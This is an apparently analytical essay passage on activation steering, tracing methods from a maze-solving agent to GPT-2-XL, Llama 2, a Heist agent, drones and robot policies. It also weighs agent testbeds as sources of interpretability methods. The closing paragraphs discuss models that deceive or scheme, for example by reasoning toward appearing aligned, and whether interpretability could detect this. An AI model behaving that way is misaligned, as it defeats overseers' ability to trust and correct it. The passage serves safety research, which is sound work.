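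The relationship between the contrast pair and the input also changed, though less obviously. In the main maze experiments, the pair came from the same maze the mouse then had to navigate. This made the subtraction exact on the starting square, and reusing a vector in another maze was a side test. "Love" and "Hate" have no such connection to the user's prompt. The closest language equivalent of the main maze experiment would be to run the user's own prompt with and without one word, then subtract the difference as the model continues that prompt. The GPT-2-XL experiments instead relied entirely on reusing vectors across inputs, which had been less dependable in the maze work.

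The table compares the two maze vectors with activation addition (ActAdd) and contrastive activation addition (CAA):

| | Cheese vector | Top-right vector | ActAdd | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast pair | A maze with and without cheese | A maze with and without a path to the corner | Two short prompts | Many questions, each with two opposite answers |
| Layer | After 8 of 15 convolutions | After 8 of 15 convolutions | Mostly 6 to 24 of 48 in GPT-2-XL | About 13 of 32 in the smaller Llama 2 |
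| Place of addition | The whole grid, at every step | The whole grid, at every step | The first few token positions | Every position after the user's prompt |
| Working sign | Minus | Plus | Plus for weddings, both for sentiment | Both for some behaviours |
| Transfer to new inputs | If the cheese is within about two squares | Often, between large mazes | To many unrelated prompts | To new questions and free text |
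| Composition | With the top-right vector | With the cheese vector | "Love" with weddings, in brief tests | With system prompts and finetuning |

### The regularities

The most general finding from the maze was that adding the difference between two forward passes to a third could shift behaviour in the expected way and leave the network otherwise competent. GPT-2-XL behaved similarly, and for topics besides weddings. Turner and colleagues made a vector for each of several one-word topics and generated 100 continuations of "Did you know that" with each. GPT-3.5 then judged whether the text was about the topic. With a coefficient of 2, relevance rose by 5 to 20 per cent for every topic except art. The method also had failures in both systems, including Turner's first attempts at further maze vectors and the French vector in GPT-2-XL.

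Composing vectors also seemed to carry over, but the evidence is weak for both mazes and language models. Neither the maze test nor the test with the "Love" and wedding vectors required a network to do two competing things.

Turner and colleagues still have high hopes for combining vectors. They imagine a model trained on the writing of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. If it imitates its training data accurately, it will assign a low probability to eloquent mathematics, and perhaps no prompt will produce any. Adding vectors for eloquence and mathematics might activate both abilities at once. Demonstrating this would require a single text with both properties, and the "Love" and wedding test did not measure whether any text had both.

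### Explanations and confidence

The maze work produced few settled explanations that later research could use. The best supported one was that subtracting the cheese vector hides the cheese at one place in the picture, which has no clear counterpart for a vector that makes a language model bring up weddings. The GPT-2-XL team instead attributed its results to language models representing features as directions, an idea with its own support in language model research.

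In his post on the top-right vector, Turner asked why one could subtract activations at all in the maze network, which is highly nonlinear and "doesn't even have a persistent residual stream". The network has three large blocks. Within a block, some layers add their output to the earlier activations, but each new block begins with a convolution whose output replaces them. In GPT-2-XL, a vector added at layer 6 stays in the running sum until the end unless a later layer cancels it.

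Turner and colleagues carried one speculative explanation over from the maze to language models. They suggest that ActAdd changes the mixture of goals a model is currently pursuing, which is the shard-theory picture behind Turner's conjecture. But in May 2023, the team described only one of its two edits to the mouse as changing a goal (going to the corner). It described the other as changing an ability (seeing cheese at a location). If the cheese vector alters what the mouse sees, its success is weak evidence that adding vectors changes goals.

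Confidence clearly did carry over, because Turner's written forecasts for language models rose and fell with the maze results. That confidence was useful even without a good explanation, since the next experiment was quick to try. The team reports that Turner produced several of the striking GPT-2-XL results in his first hour with the technique.

### Place in a picture and place in a text

The cheese vector contains a pattern of activations and, in effect, a position, because it changes only the cells near the cheese. The pattern may be more general than the vector's poor transfer suggests. A convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere, so moving the cheese to the right should shift the pattern to the right and leave it roughly unchanged, apart from effects of the edges, the pooling steps and whatever else is nearby. An experimenter could therefore shift the vector to match the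 cheese's position in a new maze. The transfer tests that Mini and colleagues describe did not shift it. If shifting it restored the effect, only the position would be specific to the first maze.

Seven more convolutions follow this layer, and each spreads information a little further. The network then flattens the grid into one long list, and a final stage gives each entry its own weights. From then on, the same signal can have different effects depending on its cell, which may partly explain why the mouse responds more to cheese in some places than in others.

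A transformer uses position differently. Each layer applies the same weights to the residual stream at every token. When a later token attends to earlier ones, the information it receives depends largely on their content, and a single attention layer can carry information across the whole text. A wedding vector added at the first word can therefore affect a token written fifty words later. Moving the vector from the front of the prompt to the middle still produced wedding words, whereas moving the cheese by more than about two squares usually made the vector computed for its old position useless.

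Attention carries information only to later tokens, whereas convolution spreads it in every direction across an image. The start of a text is therefore a good place to add a steering vector, because there it can affect everything that follows.

The two designs also differ in how long an edit lasts. The maze network has no memory, so the researchers had to subtract the vector again at every step. An ActAdd vector added at the front of a text keeps affecting new tokens through attention. CAA is closer to the maze method in this respect, because it adds its vector again at each new token.

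Attention explains how a change can reach the rest of a text, but not why the same direction represents "weddings" in so many contexts. Presumably training on varied text rewards a model for representing a topic in a reusable way. Tan and colleagues found that this reuse has limits, since the same vector often helped on some questions and had the opposite effect on others.

### How much noise each network tolerated

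Random numbers of about the same size as the cheese vector's entries made the mouse's policy incoherent. GPT-2-XL seemed much more tolerant. To measure this, Turner and colleagues first had to find out how large their steering vectors were. For each token position i, they computed

relative size = length of the vector added at i / length of the residual stream at i

With a coefficient of 1, the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector was mostly between 0.6 and 1.3 times as large as the residual stream it was added to, depending on the layer and position. With the usual coefficient of 10, it was therefore nearly ten times as large. The researchers estimate that it then made up about 90 per cent of what the later layers received at the positions where it was added.

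They then replaced the anger vector with a random vector of the same length at each position. With a coefficient of 1, the text looked much like unsteered text. With a coefficient of 10, it changed noticeably (the model began to call Shrek "she") but remained about as coherent as before.

The team also compared next-token probabilities across dozens of prompts. The anger vector changed them less overall than a random vector of the same size did, although only the anger vector made the text angry. Its effect was apparently more concentrated on relevant words.

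A vector made from random text differs from a vector of random numbers. Turner and colleagues made one by subtracting the activations for blank spaces from those for "fdsajl; fs". With a coefficient of 1,000, this vector broke the English syntax of GPT-2-XL's output, whereas the anger vector had given readable text at 2,000. The size of an addition evidently doesn't determine on its own whether it is harmful. The gibberish vector may have worked as intended, by steering the model towards gibberish.

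The published examples do show a contrast with the maze, but the two noise tests were not equivalent. In GPT-2-XL, the noise affected only two positions, which were "I" and "think" for the prompt "I think you're". The model predicts the next word from the last position, which received no noise and had already taken in information from the earlier words by layer 20.

In the maze, the noise went into the layer that held the walls, the mouse and the cheese. It may also have been larger overall than the cheese vector. Cheese affects about 25 to 100 of the 256 cells in a channel, depending on its position. If the random numbers filled all 256 cells and were as large as the vector's nonzero entries, the noise was about 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as the vector (√(256/100) to √(256/25)).

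Part of the difference may still come from the networks themselves. GPT-2-XL rescales each residual stream before a layer uses it, so noise can't make a layer's input arbitrarily large. The published diagram of the maze network shows no such step. The GPT-2-XL team also mentioned dropout, which randomly switches off some activations during training. This might train a network to correct internal errors, but the team considered that only a vague theory. A fairer comparison would add noise of the same relative size at every position in GPT-2-XL, including the last.

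### Adding only part of a vector

The team also tried adding only the first part of the wedding vector's 1,600 entries. Turner gave this a 75 per cent chance of failing, because he thought removing half the entries would leave a vector pointing in a very different direction.

The researchers used layer 6 and a coefficient of 4. They increased the share of the vector's entries in steps of 10 per cent and generated 100 continuations at each step for each of six prompts. Wedding words generally became more common as the share grew. For five of the prompts, these words appeared only when the vector contained at least 60 per cent of its entries. For the sixth, "I went up to my friend and said", they were most common at 70 per cent and less common with the whole vector.

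The general increase is less surprising than Turner expected. If the vector's length is spread evenly over its entries and the experimenter keeps a fraction f of them, the cosine of the angle between the shortened vector and the full one is √f. Keeping half the entries gives a cosine of about 0.71, or an angle of 45 degrees, whereas two random directions in 1,600 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. The shortened vector also extends only a fraction f as far in the original direction. Adding 70 per cent of the entries with a coefficient of 4 therefore moves the activations about as far in that direction as adding the full vector with a coefficient of 2.8.

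This suggests a simple explanation for the peak at 70 per cent: the full vector was too strong for that prompt. Turner and colleagues instead saw the peak as some evidence that the wedding feature lines up with particular entries of the residual stream, though they called their account speculative. One could test the two explanations by adding the whole vector with coefficients from 0 to 4 and checking whether wedding words follow the same curve.

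A partial cheese vector would behave less smoothly. Leaving out the cells around the cheese would remove the effect, while leaving out distant cells would change nothing, because the vector is zero there. The cheese signal is spread more evenly across channels than across cells. Mini and colleagues found that editing several cheese-tracking channels redirected the mouse better than editing one, even when the single-channel edit was larger.

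### Vectors that work in one direction

Turner and colleagues noticed that the wedding vector resembled the top-right vector. They varied the wedding vector's coefficient from −1 to 4 at layer 16 and measured perplexity on the wedding and shipping sentences. They describe the effect as "saturating and unidirectional", meaning that it levels off and that subtracting the vector does little. They recall that in the maze, a coefficient of 2 attracted the mouse no more strongly than 1, and subtracting the top-right vector didn't repel the mouse from the corner. Two months earlier, Turner had still suggested adding the vector once or twice for a stronger attraction.

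Saturation could have different causes in the two networks. In GPT-2-XL, rescaling limits the effect of a large coefficient. In the maze, probabilities can't exceed 1, so once the mouse is heading for the corner on nearly every square, a stronger push changes little. The coefficients don't match well either, since the wedding effect kept growing up to about 3.

A more promising explanation for why both vectors work in only one direction is that the working direction produces activations that a real maze would produce, while the opposite direction may not. If A is the activations in an ordinary maze and T is its top-right vector, then on the starting square A + T is exactly what the network computes for the maze with the added path, but A − T need not correspond to any maze. Similarly, if B is the activations without cheese and C is the cheese vector, the activations with cheese are B + C.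 Subtracting C gives B, which a real maze produces, but adding C gives B + 2C, which a real maze probably doesn't produce.

In both cases, the sign that works moves the activations towards a state the network encounters in practice, while the other sign pushes them past one. The wedding vector has a similar structure because it contrasts weddings with a blank space. A text about shipping has no wedding content for subtraction to remove. Subtracting the vector from a sentence about weddings changes only the front of the text, so later words about weddings remain.

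If this is right, whether adding or subtracting a vector works depends on which maze the experimenter starts with. Subtracting the top-right vector in a maze that already has the extra path should make the corner less attractive, and adding the cheese vector in a maze without cheese should attract the mouse to an empty square. These predictions would need to be tested on squares other than the starting square, where the arithmetic guarantees that the activations match those for the other maze.

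This explanation can't be complete, however. In the network trained with a 6×6 cheese region, adding the cheese vector made the mouse more attracted to the cheese in the one maze Turner tried. The top-right vector still worked at a coefficient of 10, which pushes activations well beyond those produced by any ordinary maze.

CAA has a better chance of working in both directions because its pairs consist of opposites. If p and n are the activations for the two answers, reversing the vector gives

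−(p − n) = n − p

which is the vector one would get by swapping the answers. Both signs therefore point towards answers the model can give. CAA also adds its vector at every position after the prompt, so a subtraction can affect each new token directly. This doesn't guarantee success in both directions. For sycophancy, both signs lowered the multiple-choice score.

ActAdd also worked in both directions when its two prompts were opposites. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner and colleagues tried to make models continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. They list only the "Love" minus "Hate" vector for this test, so they presumably subtracted it to produce negative text. On Meta's OPT model, steering raised the share of negative continuations from 17.5 to 43.2 per cent and the share of positive ones from 44.5 to 56.4 per cent. (An appendix gives the second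 gain as 21 points, but the figures in the main results give 12.) On LLaMA-3, the negative share rose by 13 points and the positive share by 25.

With the same pair of words, the negative direction gained more on OPT and the positive direction gained more on LLaMA-3. The effect evidently depends on the network as well as the pair, as results from the 5×5 and 6×6 maze networks had already suggested. The wedding and top-right vectors resemble each other, but nobody has shown that the resemblance has a shared cause. The wedding test also used a lopsided range of coefficients, from −1 to 4.

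### The claim that middle layers work best

Turner and colleagues write that ActAdd is most effective when it intervenes at the middle layers, "as expected from past work". They cite Subramani and colleagues' paper on GPT-2 and Mini and colleagues' paper on the maze-solving network. They are claiming that a pattern found in one network also holds in another.

The best layer for steering GPT-2-XL depended on the vector and on what the researchers measured. Steering towards weddings worked even at the first layer and was most effective at layer 6 of 48, an eighth of the way through. Somewhat later layers looked better when the vector also had to leave unrelated predictions unchanged. For a "worst" vector tested on restaurant reviews, the researchers thought layers 6 to 18 were best. A few vectors, such as the one for conspiracy theories, were added near the middle.

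The maze paper is weak support for the general claim that steering is most effective around the middle layers. Mini and colleagues report their vector results for a single layer and don't compare it with others. Turner's search found only one useful layer, whereas effectiveness in GPT-2-XL rises and falls gradually across layers. One successful layer isn't enough to show a peak.

No explanation connects the two cases either. At the maze layer, distant cells still have no information about the cheese. In a transformer, attention can combine information from the whole preceding text in the first layer, so being halfway through the network means something different. In Llama 2, CAA works best in layers soon after the activations begin to separate by behaviour, which may help explain why those layers work, but nothing comparable is known about the maze policy.

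The practice of trying several layers carried over, as did an expectation about where to look. Someone steering an unfamiliar model can reasonably include the middle layers in a search, but the maze result gives no reason to skip the early ones.

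## What the case shows about agent testbeds as sources of methods

An agent testbed is a small trained agent in a simple environment that researchers use to develop or test ways of studying networks. The maze mouse served as one for activation steering. Whether the field needed the mouse is a question about the past. Someone deciding what to study next wants to know whether other small agents are likely to yield useful methods too. The argument that they are has three premises:

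1. A small agent makes the effect of an intervention cheap to see.
2. A method that works in the agent relies on properties that other trained networks share.
3. The success of steering was not one lucky case among many failures.

If any of these is false, a researcher may do better to experiment on language models from the start.

### What makes a small agent cheap to study

A map of arrows shows what the mouse would do on every square of a maze, and drawing it takes at most a few hundred forward passes of a small network. Researchers can also make a cleaner contrast in the game than in most text, because they can remove the cheese and leave every other pixel unchanged.

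The same kind of experiment can take a lot of work with robots. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, study networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They point out that a changed movement may be noise, and that a meaningful outcome appears only after the robot has taken many correct steps. Researchers therefore have to let each run finish.

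But language models are easy to study too. In complaining about robots, Jin and colleagues partly credit language models with output that people can simply read. The GPT-2-XL team got several of its striking results within an hour. Compared with a small language model, the mouse is therefore useful more for its exact contrasts and the complete view of its behaviour than for its speed.

A testbed that makes effects easy to see may also make them easier to produce. The maze has a very obvious feature, its bright yellow cheese. Mini and colleagues raised this possibility in March 2023, writing that the cheese vector might be mostly "a neat trick which sometimes works" where one obvious feature affects decisions.

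Other games rule out some experiments, so the choice of game partly determines which methods researchers can develop. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, researchers have worked out in detail how an agent plans. But according to *Searching for Goals*, which studies an agent in the Minecraft-like game Craftax, the Sokoban environment makes it infeasible to redirect the agent to a new target.

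### A Heist agent with several targets

The best check on whether the maze methods rely on shared properties is a University of Cape Town master's thesis on an agent that plays Heist, another Procgen game. The published summary dates from late 2025 or later, since one illustration was made with an image generator that Google released in November 2025.

In Heist, the agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red. Each key opens a lock, and a gem is behind the last lock. The agent's network has five convolutional layers, compared with fifteen in the mouse's network. It trained for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels and mastered the game.

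The researcher first examined how the network represents its targets by running the agent along a fixed route from the foot of a T-shaped maze. At every step, the researcher recorded the activations four times, once with each of the three keys and once with the gem at the end of the route. Eleven channels had tracked the cheese in the maze network, but in the Heist network the same channels were active for all four objects, at different levels. During a run, a channel's average activation rose and fell in nearly the same pattern for every object, with mean correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in two of the layers.

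If the level of activation encodes the target, shifting the level should change the target. The researcher built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, then added the same number to every activation in a layer. This is steering with a very plain vector:

h′ = h + c·(1, 1, …, 1)

The table shows which object the agent went for:

| Layer | Offset c | Object | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
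| None | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| Last convolutional layer | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| Last convolutional layer | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| An early convolutional layer | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| An early convolutional layer | +0.40 | Gem | 12% |

An offset in the first layer sent the agent to the gem in up to 50 per cent of runs. The agent could still navigate, though at extreme offsets it more often collected nothing. Steering towards or away from a particular object, as in the maze work, gave far less precise control. The summary includes no figures for that comparison.

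The study's explanation is that strongly negative activations mark where the agent still has something to do, and they move close to zero as it collects each object. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 near the end. Raising all the activations therefore makes the network's state resemble a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green one comes next. This accounts for the green key but not the red one, which the agent favours under a negative offset in the last convolutional layer or a positive offset in an earlier layer. The researcher concedes that it is hard to know in advance which values will work.

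A second intervention tested the explanation more directly. The researcher set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross, which should remove any sign that something is left to do there. The agent then always went to the fourth arm, whichever objects the other three held. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. The zeroing result is better evidence about the mechanism than the offset results, because zero is within the usual range of these activations and the large offsets push the network outside it.

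In Heist, as in the maze, adding a fixed vector can redirect an agent without ruining its ability to navigate. The method for finding the vector did not transfer well, and neither did the finding that certain channels track a particular target. A different contrast pair might have made the method work in Heist. Subtracting activations early in a game from those late in the same game should give a mostly positive vector, much like the uniform offset.

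The two networks also process information in a similar order. Simple classifiers could identify the Heist agent's current target from the middle convolutional layers with up to 99.3 per cent accuracy, but could predict its direction of movement only 63.6 per cent of the time. In later layers, accuracy fell for the target and rose slightly for the direction. The maze network likewise seemed to turn locations into directions near its end. An experimenter who wants to change either agent's destination should probably intervene before the network makes that conversion.

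The researcher attributes the shared channels to the game's several objectives. That is plausible, but the network was also much smaller than the mouse's and was trained on unlimited levels instead of 100,000 mazes, and these differences could matter too. Most of the results come from one saved version of one network. The researcher calls replication in other environments and architectures the most critical next step, but defends close study of a single agent as a way to learn about deep learning more generally.

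### Steering robots

Drones are a more practical test. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, steered a policy that flies small quadrotors to goal locations around obstacles. Like the mouse, the policy learned by reinforcement learning and contains no language model. They trained a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features and picked the features that correlated with the behaviour they wanted to change. A second, smaller policy then edited each chosen feature ℓ at every moment of the flight:

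ℓ′ = m·ℓ + c

If m is always 1 and c is constant, this is ordinary steering. The second policy instead chooses m and c at each step, based on what the drone senses and what the task requires. Das and colleagues report that it controlled the drones' speed, kept them in formation and made them avoid surveillance cameras, in simulation and in physical tests.

The cameras did not exist when the original policy trained, and the researchers note that its activations do not directly represent avoiding them. The second policy received information about the cameras and was rewarded for evading them, so it may simply have learned to steer the drone by manipulating the original policy's activations. The result shows that one can control a drone through its activations, but it gives little support to the idea that drones, mice and language models all encode goals as fixed directions.

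Fixed vectors have worked in robots too, mostly in policies built on vision-language models. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) describes a vector that makes a navigation model reason instead of going straight to an action. The researchers computed the vector by averaging activations from simulated runs, then used it on a real robot without collecting new data. Across four settings, the averaged vector had the intended effect in 20 to 100 per cent of cases, compared with no more than 3 per cent for random vectors. In more than 40 real-world trials, an operator switched the vector on only after the robot went wrong or got stuck. The robot recovered from 59.3 per cent of its failures, which would fit 16 recoveries out of 27.

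The random control is stronger than the one in the maze work, which was reported without figures. But a person still had to notice each failure, and the researchers say that triggering the vector automatically needs more work.

*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) steers robot policies using the contrast between successful and failed runs. In steered runs that succeeded, the activations followed the usual course of a successful run. In those that failed, they either moved only part of the way towards that course or drifted back towards the pattern of failed runs. An edit at one moment evidently doesn't determine what an agent will do for the rest of a run.

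These robots inherit much of their network from a language or vision-language model, so their success says less about small game-playing agents than the drones do. They also show how much two similar networks can differ. Jin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on two robot policies, OpenVLA and π0.5. They then replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and measured how often the robot still completed its tasks:

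| Policy and layer | Variation that the reconstruction captures | Success without replacement | Success with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 16 | 99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8% |

The reconstructions were about equally accurate, but the same procedure left π0.5 almost unharmed and paralysed OpenVLA. Jin and colleagues trace the difference to how each policy produces movements. OpenVLA chooses each movement from a fixed set of steps, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one. A robot that stops moving also keeps seeing the same scene, so nothing in its input prompts it to start again. π0.5 outputs continuous movements and tolerates small errors. The researchers conclude that the right place to intervene depends on the architecture. If a method can work on one robot policy and fail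 on another, a single success in a maze can't establish that it relies on properties all networks share.

### Whether steering was a lucky case

Turner argued in 2023 that the cheese vector was probably not an oddity of one network, because it was the first idea his team tried, on the first network it loaded, in the first environment it investigated. The argument has some merit. A first attempt is ten times as likely to succeed if half of all such ideas work as it is if one in twenty works, so an immediate success is evidence for the more optimistic view.

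That calculation is right for a team chosen in advance, but people know about this team because it succeeded. Suppose twenty teams each try one idea with a 5 per cent chance of working. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

and the successful team would be able to give the same argument as Turner. His check on the other maze networks rules out luck in the choice of network, but not in the choice of game or method.

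Steering is not the only important method to move from small agents to language models. Kenneth Li's group went from editing a network that predicted Othello moves to making language models more truthful. That network predicted legal moves without trying to win, so it may not be close enough to an agent to count. A much bigger example is a method for training networks rather than understanding them. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind demonstrated training from human feedback on Atari games and simulated robots in 2017, before it became a standard way to train chatbots.

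At least as many interpretability methods have moved into agent research as out of it. Mini and colleagues modelled their resampling test on causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research had developed on small transformers. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a network by swapping in activations from inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. *Understanding RL Vision* combined two existing techniques, attribution and dimensionality reduction, to study its CoinRun agent. Sparse autoencoders became popular through work on language models, and researchers have since applied them to games and robots. Steering itself has returned to agent research, where Das and colleagues credit language-model research with the idea.

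Some of these imported methods contributed little. Sparse autoencoders trained on the Heist agent preserved its performance almost perfectly but showed the same shared pattern as the original channels. But this result helped rule out separate features for each object hidden in the mixture. The "logit lens", a standard language-model tool, can't be used on robot policies in its usual form because it converts a model's intermediate activations into words, while robot policies produce movements.

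Failed steering attempts are harder to find than successful ones. Turner did not list his failed vectors, and the Heist study reports a wide variety of weaker steering attempts in half a sentence. The activations in Wei's example of a key vector are hypothetical, so his slides report neither a success nor a failure.

It is possible to make a rough count. Published work covers at least eleven projects that examined the inside of a game-playing network:

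- the CoinRun agent
- DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero
- the Othello network
- a small transformer that Joseph Bloom studied in a grid world
- the maze mouse
- the later analysis of the mouse's final layers
- another Procgen maze network, studied by Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*
- Wei's MiniGrid agents
- the Heist agent
- the Sokoban agent
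- the Craftax agent

Two of the eleven projects, Othello and the mouse, led their researchers to a way of steering language models. Even if the list were a random sample, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. The list isn't random, because unsuccessful projects are less likely to be on it. Most of the listed projects also set out to explain an agent and never tried to produce a method for use elsewhere. Trim and Grayston, for example, identified features for walls and pathways and found that their agent, too, was drawn to the top-right corner. The later projects have also had less time to influence anyone. These cases show that work on agents can supply methods for language models, but they don't establish how often this happens.

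### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists have a similar problem with laboratory animals. Aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould, cause cancer in rats, but experiments on mice found no such effect. To know which result applies to humans, biologists have to know which animal humans resemble in the relevant way. Showing that a model is similar enough to its target seems to require the knowledge of the target that the model was supposed to supply. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

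Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives the simplest form of the circle. Suppose that X causes Y through Z in the model. To apply this to the target, a researcher might check that X causes Z and Z causes Y there. But the researcher would then already know that X causes Y in the target, so the model would be redundant.

Steel's solution is to compare only some of the steps, especially late ones that any difference would have to affect. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* describes how this worked for aflatoxins. Mice, rats and humans all begin to break down the poison in a similar way. In the next stage, mice detoxify it very effectively, whereas rats and humans do not. That makes the rat the better model for humans, and researchers could learn this without poisoning people.

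Methods mostly avoid the extrapolator's circle, because researchers can try them on the target. Feeding people aflatoxin would be unethical, but anyone with a copy of GPT-2-XL can add a vector to its activations and read the output. Turner's team didn't have to show that GPT-2-XL resembles a maze network, because they could test the idea they got from the maze result directly on GPT-2-XL.

Trott also states the other half of the dilemma: if researchers can test the target directly, what good is the model? For a method, the answer is that the model may save effort. Suppose a trial costs c in the testbed and C in the target. A share s of ideas works in the testbed, a share p of all ideas works in the target, and a share q of those that pass in the testbed also works in the target. The average cost of finding one method that works in the target is then

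C/p without the testbed, and (c/s + C)/q with it

Suppose c is 1, C is 10, and s and p are both 0.1. If q is 0.4, the testbed halves the effort required, from 100 to 50. If q is 0.1, success in the testbed doesn't predict success in the target, and the effort required doubles to 200. If a trial in the target also takes only 1 unit of effort, the testbed raises the effort required from 10 to 27.5, even when q is 0.4.

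These numbers are invented, but the formula shows that testbeds are most useful when trials in the target take a lot of resources and success in the testbed is informative. Steering GPT-2-XL took so few resources that screening ideas in a maze could hardly have saved much. The maze did give Turner the confidence to try, a benefit the formula leaves out. Physical robots or very large models are better candidates for screening if q is high enough, but nobody has measured q. Screening also discards ideas that would work only in the target. A maze network can't follow a system prompt, so it can't be used to compare steering with prompting.

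Testing a method on the target model avoids the circularity only if researchers can observe whether the method worked. When they steer a model toward weddings, they can count the wedding-related words in its output. Turner also hoped, more ambitiously, that one might subtract deception from an advanced model, but a model that deceives well may give the same answers before and after a failed edit. To judge the edit, researchers would need an independent way to tell whether the model is deceptive, which is close to what they lacked in the first place.

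Khosrowi argues that Steel's comparison of steps is much less help in predicting the effect of an intervention nobody has tried in the target than in explaining an effect already observed there, at least for economists who rely on statistical data. Judging whether steering will work on next year's model requires that kind of prediction. The Gemini project gives reason for caution, because its vectors lost their advantage over prompting between one version and the next.

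### Findings are harder to export than methods

A method developed on a small agent is useful for language models if it works on them, but a finding about how the agent's network represents something carries over only if it is also true of language models. Few findings from small agents have passed that test. The finding that certain channels track the cheese did not hold even in the Heist network, which plays a game from the same collection. Researchers would have to look inside a language model to learn whether it has anything similar, and they would then no longer need the maze agent as evidence.

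Interpretability researchers can record every activation in a language model they have access to, whereas biologists cannot observe much of human metabolism. But the researchers do not understand what the activations mean, so they do not know which stages to compare. The maze and Heist agents can be compared at the point where a target becomes a direction of movement, but there is no agreed counterpart to that point in a language model.

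Some findings may also depend on how people choose to describe a network. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine attempts to detect goals from behaviour and from internal states, and conclude that neither can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, the claim that the mouse has a "goal representation" is not an objective finding that could also be true or false of a language model. Their objection affects methods much less, because raising an activation in channel 55 often moves the mouse to a new place, whatever one calls the channel.

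The best reason to pursue findings anyway is that some questions about advanced systems concern mechanisms, and researchers may be able to see a whole mechanism only in a small agent. The Sokoban work is the most complete example. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes channels that store the agent's future moves. A high value at a square means the agent will push a box on that square in the channel's direction. The network extends these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, and negative values at obstacles prune the paths that would run into them.

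Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who has worked on the Sokoban agent, said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2025) that he wants to use interpretability to detect scheming, by which he means an AI acting to further goals of its own. If a scheming model planned ahead as the Sokoban agent does, knowing what planning looks like inside a network could help to catch it. But he says the reasoning from "I want X" to "I should appear aligned" is short, so a model might act on it reactively, without extended planning. The mechanisms he was hoping to catch it with might then not work.
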